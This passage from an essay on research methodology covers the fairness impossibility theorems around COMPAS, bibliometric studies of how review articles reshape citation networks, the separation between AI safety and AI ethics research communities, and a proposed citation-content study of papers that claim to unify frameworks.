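The formula follows from counting. In a group of N people, the program correctly labels Np(1 − FNR) as high risk. For every correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by N(1 − p), the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the formula.

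Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and that PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both. In the first group, FPR = 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In the second, FPR = 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. People in the first group who do not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk label as those in the second, although the program meets the other two criteria.

A designer can choose which quantity differs, but cannot remove the difference. The table shows three options for the same two groups.

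| What the designer makes equal | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FNR | 0.80 in both | 0.20 in both | 0.20 and 0.05 |
| PPV and FPR | 0.80 in both | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.05 in both |
| FNR and FPR | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.20 in both | 0.20 in both |

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if every high-risk label is correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem in 2016 for programs that give each person a risk score instead of a label. In the terms introduced for AI safety frameworks, the criteria are incompatible.

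### What fairness researchers did next

The theorems did not eliminate any of the criteria, and some researchers measured what had to be given up to satisfy them. Sam Corbett-Davies and co-authors (2017) found that the policy that best served public safety applied the same risk threshold to everyone, whereas common fairness constraints required different thresholds for different groups. Geoff Pleiss and co-authors (2017) proved that programs whose risk scores are accurate within each group can generally equalize only one kind of error across groups, and that no way of doing so is better than randomly withholding some of a program's predictions.

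The second row of the table has the same drawback, because its equal numbers can come from making the program worse for one group without making it better for anyone else. For example, they can result from randomly removing three-quarters of the first group's high-risk labels in the first row. The remaining labels are just as accurate and the false positive rates match, but the program now misses 80 percent of reoffenders in that group.

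Others questioned how much an exact impossibility matters in practice. If the base rates in the example were 0.50 and 0.45, the false positive rates would be 0.20 and about 0.16, a gap that some people might accept. Andrew Bell and co-authors (2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many models that nearly met several criteria at once, including on real datasets. The theorem remains true, but it is less restrictive in practice when base rates are similar or a designer can tolerate a small gap.

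A third response questioned whether the criteria capture fairness at all. The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) imagined people who each carry a coin with a known bias. A program predicts each coin's chance of landing heads from its bias alone. Nobody seems to be treated unfairly, but if people with different coins are sorted into two rooms, the program can violate nearly all the standard criteria. Hedden concluded that only accuracy of the scores within each group could plausibly be a requirement of fairness. Ben Green (2022) argued for looking beyond the formulas to the social inequalities behind different base rates and to what institutions do with a prediction.

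Before the proof of incompatibility, defenders and critics of COMPAS could each present a statistic as if it settled the matter. The proof gave both sides a common problem, because each now had to explain why one kind of error mattered more than another. It showed that they disagreed about this question, which could not be settled mathematically.

### How much four chosen histories can establish

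These cases were chosen because they turned out differently, so they can't show how often linked frameworks merge, but they can disprove simple generalizations. Causal inference shows that researchers may keep two frameworks even when they know precisely how the two are related. Privacy shows that the number of definitions may not fall even when it is easy to convert between them. Fairness shows that a proof that rival positions conflict can increase contact between the people who hold them.

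Causes are harder to establish. Imbens's explanation fits the history of regression discontinuity, but economists also gained larger datasets and faster computers in the decades before they adopted it. Differential privacy had both mathematical advantages and powerful institutional users, and we cannot separate their effects using its history alone. Several accounts also come from people with a stake in the outcome. Baelde and colleagues, for example, described the limits of soundness theorems while presenting an alternative.

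Another, less obvious bias in the selection is that all four fields produced enough later work for someone to write a survey or an essay about them. A comparison like this would probably miss a theorem that linked two frameworks and was then forgotten. A stronger study would list every such theorem from a given period before looking at what followed, then trace them all.

The analogy with AI safety is also limited. Abadi and Rogaway were connecting communities that had worked apart for years, but many of the researchers behind rival accounts of wireheading, value learning and shutdown already knew one another's work, so introducing the two sides is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Economics may be the closer parallel, because researchers there understood the alternative and still had practical reasons not to switch.

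## Citation and co-authorship data on how research areas join or divide

Citation databases cover millions of papers, so they can reveal patterns that a few selected case histories cannot, but those patterns are limited to what researchers cite and whom they write with. There seems to be no large study of translations between formal frameworks. The closest evidence comes from studies of review articles, which also bring scattered work together, and of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics.

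### What happens to papers after a review

*Creative Destruction* (McMahan and McFarland, 2021) covers 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. It counts only articles in the *Annual Reviews* journals, whose editors invite experts to summarize a field, as reviews. These reviews cited about 9 percent of the sampled articles.

Their model predicts how many citations an article receives each year. Citations usually rise for a few years and then fall, so the model fits a separate curve to each article and estimates how far the curve shifts after a review. It also adjusts for the journal, the subject and how suitable the article was for review, judged by how often other papers cited it alongside reviewed work. In simplified form,

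log(expected citations) = the article's own curve + β log₂(1 + number of reviews) + adjustments.

The effect β can differ between articles and averages about −0.12. A first review raises log₂(1 + number of reviews) from 0 to 1, which multiplies the average article's expected citations in each later year by e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.89, a loss of about 11 percent. Among articles that a review cited, however, the median multiplier is 0.617, a loss of nearly 40 percent.

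The 11 percent average covers all articles, including the large majority that no review cited. Those articles provide no information about the effect of a review, and McMahan and McFarland note that including them may pull the average toward zero. When McMahan and McFarland let the effect vary only between journals, the average β was about −0.40, a loss of 33 percent. The median of nearly 40 percent therefore better describes what happened to reviewed articles.

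Both figures are exact only for a first review, because the model uses the logarithm of the number of reviews. With three reviews the logarithm is 2, which should leave the average article 21 percent below its unreviewed level (0.89² ≈ 0.79). The paper gives about 30 percent, which would fit a model that used the number of reviews itself.

About 30 percent of articles cited in a review gain citations, and roughly an eighth of those more than double their count. To see which works gain attention, McMahan and McFarland drew a network of the works each review cites, linking two works whenever another article cites both. They compared the seven years before each review with the seven years after, and matched about 6,500 reviews with similar articles published elsewhere.

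Before a review was published, the typical network of papers had several tight clusters with few links between them. Afterwards, the clusters loosened and more links ran through a few hubs. For example, a 1997 review of climate research covered separate clusters on regional policy, uncertainty and climate modeling. After the review, a little-cited paper that had connected two of these clusters became the center of a single dense network.

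Works that were already central and also bridged clusters were generally the most likely to become hubs, but the effect was small. A work in the top 5 percent for both centrality and bridging gained a little over a tenth of a standard deviation in centrality.

The reviews may not have caused these changes. In the newsletter *New Things Under the Sun*, Clancy points out that fields may consolidate anyway and reviews may merely record it. McMahan and McFarland found nearly the same changes when they ignored every later paper that cited the review. They take this as evidence that reviews influence people beyond their direct readers, but the same result would be expected if the field was already consolidating.

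Clancy also describes a randomized experiment by Thompson and Hanley, who commissioned 98 Wikipedia articles and published half of them. Academic papers cited in the published half later received 91 percent more citations than those cited in the unpublished half. A summary can therefore change what researchers cite. The cited papers probably gained here because researchers rarely cite Wikipedia, whereas they can cite an *Annual Reviews* article in place of the papers it summarizes.

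### Whether reviews can stand in for translations

Review articles are much weaker evidence of reconciliation than formal translations. A review can persuade readers that two groups are studying the same problem, but it usually gives no rule for carrying a theorem from one framework to another. Later papers may also cite two works together only to contrast them. *Annual Reviews* articles have an authority that ordinary conference papers lack. The journal articles in the sample also represent AI safety poorly, since much of that work appears at conferences, as preprints or on forums.

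The study shows why a falling citation count is hard to interpret. If a unifying paper has the same effect as a review, the papers it unifies will lose citations. A falling count could therefore mean that researchers have abandoned the older frameworks or that they now learn them from the newer paper. The sociologist Robert Merton called the extreme case "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source.

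Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, tried to measure directly how much each of 49 million works published from 1960 to 2024 drew attention away from the works it cited. Papers that cited unusual combinations of sources tended to score lower on this measure, which suggests that work joining distant areas more often consolidates existing ideas than replaces them.

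In one of their examples of displacement, Li and colleagues judge that Alan Turing's account of computation, based on an imaginary machine, displaced Alonzo Church's lambda calculus within a year. This happened even though Turing had proved that the two define the same computable functions. The lambda calculus survived and later became the basis of functional programming languages.

### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

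Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the separation between the two fields. They selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtering first by keyword and then with a language model. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labeled authors in the same way, based on their papers.

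Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one group. They describe these as collaborations between people who work only on safety or only on ethics. But the figure covers collaborations among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and only 27 percent of those authors are pure safety and 22 percent pure ethics. The other 51 percent are mixed.

The definitions also rule out any collaboration between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author. If two people write a pure safety paper together, both have worked on safety, so neither can be a pure ethics author. If only pure authors were counted, 100 percent of collaborations would therefore be within a group. The published percentages fit a count with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to one of them.

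Some of the separation comes from how researchers are labeled. Co-authors tend to receive similar labels, whatever else they work on, because they share at least one paper and its keywords. In these two groups, 83.1 percent of collaboration links stay within a group, compared with about half if people chose collaborators at random. Roytburg and Miller tested this result by randomly reassigning the labels, but doing so also removes the similarity that comes from sharing a paper, so the test can't show how much of the gap reflects a preference for one's own group.

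The keywords are another source of error. In a check against papers labeled by hand, the lists caught 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, with false positive rates of 41 and 56 percent. The language model then removed irrelevant papers, but the labels of the rest still depend on keywords. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase can get a paper labeled as mixed. There is also no agreed standard to check the labels against, as ETO's *How we define AI safety* notes.

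According to the study's summary, 5 percent of papers also account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields. The detailed results, however, measure authors rather than papers, giving the share of shortest paths between safety and ethics authors that pass through the 5 percent of authors with the most collaborators.

| Network | Routes through the top 5% of authors | After removing 200 leading authors |
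|---|---|---|
| As observed | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| Same links, labels reassigned at random | 86.4% | 47.5% |
| Links rewired at random | 77.0% | 18.3% |

Random field labels give almost the same concentration, and almost the same drop when the leading authors are removed. Most of the pattern therefore reflects a few prolific people who connect everyone, and would appear however the fields were divided.

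A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connects 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, less than the 21.5 percent expected if authors were labeled at random. But such a chain connects only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs, compared with 23.6 percent of safety–safety pairs, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, provide better evidence of a divide, using neither keyword labels nor co-authorship. They sorted 3,555 papers by conference, laboratory and individual researcher, and found that 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never refer to the other field. They also had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both, and 95.4 percent of papers fell into a category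 they call disengagement. When the researchers checked a sample of the ratings, their agreement with the model was fair or moderate at first, and substantial after they reconsidered cases in light of its reasons. The divide is probably real, but the 83.1 percent figure is not a reliable measure of its size.

The two fields engage with each other most directly on value alignment. Learning or modeling rewards is a topic in 25 percent of the papers that integrate the fields and 38 percent of those that confront the other side, compared with 10 percent of disengaged papers. Some of these papers use reward modeling to examine whose values a system should follow, while others express doubt that a single target can represent contested values.

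All these figures describe communities of researchers, not formal frameworks. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem", so papers with incompatible definitions of reward hacking would receive the same label. A safety paper and an ethics paper that use the same equations could still receive different labels.

The number of research communities an analyst finds in AI safety depends partly on whether the analyst groups papers by citations or by wording. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used citations and found reward learning spread over three clusters. Jan Kirchner and co-authors used the wording of titles and abstracts, which put reward learning and assistance games in one cluster and "value alignment" in another, according to *Ten Hard Problems in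 Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024). Neither method shows whether a theorem in one framework holds in another.

### Three explanations for separation

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that rival scientific theories can be *incommensurable*. They may use the same words with different meanings, and no neutral vocabulary can fully express both. "Mass", for example, means something different in Newton's physics and in Einstein's. If Kuhn is right, translations between rival frameworks should fail at central terms, and a field should change mainly by replacing one framework with another.

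*The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation from a Trading Zones Perspective* summarizes the historian Peter Galison's study of how branches of physics cooperated during the twentieth century. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers met in what he called *trading zones*, where they developed limited shared languages for particular tasks, much as traders do, without adopting one another's whole view of physics. If rival frameworks follow this pattern, researchers will share some tools or calculations while keeping their own theories.

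Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described *boundary objects*, which several groups use in different ways. *Model organism as boundary object* quotes their definition of them as "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but robust enough to keep a common identity. *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research* quotes Star's remark that they let groups work together "without consensus". If boundary objects explain why rival frameworks stay apart, we should find rival groups using the same task, diagram or word for different purposes, without necessarily coming to agree.

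| Explanation | Prediction for rival frameworks | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurability | Central terms resist translation, and one framework replaces the other | Close reading of how each group uses the terms, and data on displacement |
| Trading zones | Groups share methods but keep separate theories | Whether papers from both groups cite the same methods |
| Boundary objects | Groups use one object for different purposes | The text around each citation |

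Low rates of collaboration fit all three explanations, and would also fit separate funding or conferences. The many mixed authors are not clear evidence against incommensurability, because a keyword doesn't show that someone has mastered both vocabularies. Co-authorship data also misses boundary objects, because it records only connections between people. *Communities of practice in life sciences and the need for brokering* distinguishes connections through people from connections through objects, and describes researchers and teachers who share many objects but have few people to connect them.

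Citation data can test part of the trading-zone account. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) examined how 2,103 papers cited 30 well-known works. The papers cited two methods together 1.36 times as often as the works' popularity would predict, and a method with a theory 0.82 times as often as predicted. This is consistent with a field whose traditions share methods but keep separate theories. The study covers only one field at one point in time, and it measures citation rather than adoption.

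McMahan and McFarland's results are less informative about rivalry. Bridging works could serve as shared languages or boundary objects, but many of the clusters that a review joins are complementary parts of a subject, whereas Kuhn's account concerns frameworks that compete to describe the same thing.

Single cases in AI safety are more informative than these large counts. Armstrong translated between two reward-learning frameworks that defined "environment" differently, so a difference in meaning does not always prevent translation. The tomato-watering task resembles a boundary object because groups with different definitions of reward hacking can share it.

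### The missing study of unifying papers

Nobody appears to have published a study of how later papers use a unifying result in AI safety. For causal diagrams, reward-rational choice and direct preference optimization, the available evidence of later use is a citation count and some follow-up papers. The closest bibliographic work covers other questions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) classifies the philosophical positions of 94 influential papers, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) presents a plan to measure research practices, with a pilot of only ten papers.

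Counting citations would not fill the gap, because papers can change a claim when they cite it. *Citation concept analysis (CCA)* (2019) describes Greenberg's study of 242 biomedical papers, with 675 citations, about one belief concerning the protein β-amyloid. Some authors had presented a hypothesis as fact merely by citing it. Later papers did something milder with the 2022 definition of reward hacking, restating it as a stronger or simpler claim.

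A better precedent comes from research on human-computer interaction (HCI). *What We Talk About When We Talk About Frameworks in HCI* (2026) describes Velt and co-authors' citation analysis of the Trajectories Framework. The framework's creators proposed it mainly as a conceptual tool, but later researchers' uses covered all five functions in the paper's classification.

For AI safety, researchers could start by listing every paper that claims to unify or translate between frameworks, including those that hardly anyone cited. They could then read each later citation and sort it into one of four categories, adapting the scheme in *Citation content analysis (cca)* (2012), which separates background references from those that help build a theory:

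- *Background*: the later paper only mentions the work.
- *Adoption*: it states its own problem in the unifying framework.
- *Transfer*: it uses the translation to carry a result from one framework to another.
- *Dispute*: it argues that the translation is wrong or loses something important.

Only transfer would show directly that a translation did what its authors intended. A paper could adopt the unifying framework but ignore the older ones, which would add another framework without connecting the existing ones.

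The study would also need a comparison group. Suppose that 10 percent of papers citing either of two frameworks cited both before a translation between them, and 30 percent did afterward. If the share for similar pairs with no translation rose from 10 to 25 percent over the same years, the translation could explain at most about 5 of the 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a rise of this kind is plausible in a fast-growing field.

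Existing databases could supply much of the sample. Riedel and Deibel assembled an early bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer collection of nearly 4,000 papers, which started with about 350 and added others that cited at least three of them. Its creator acknowledges that it underrepresents blog posts. This is a serious gap here, because Armstrong's definition of wireheading and Everitt's reply both appeared on a forum.

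Two people could manage this work by reading 50 citing papers in full and comparing their classifications. To learn why researchers kept or changed frameworks, they would also need to interview authors, including some who knew of a translation but never cited it.
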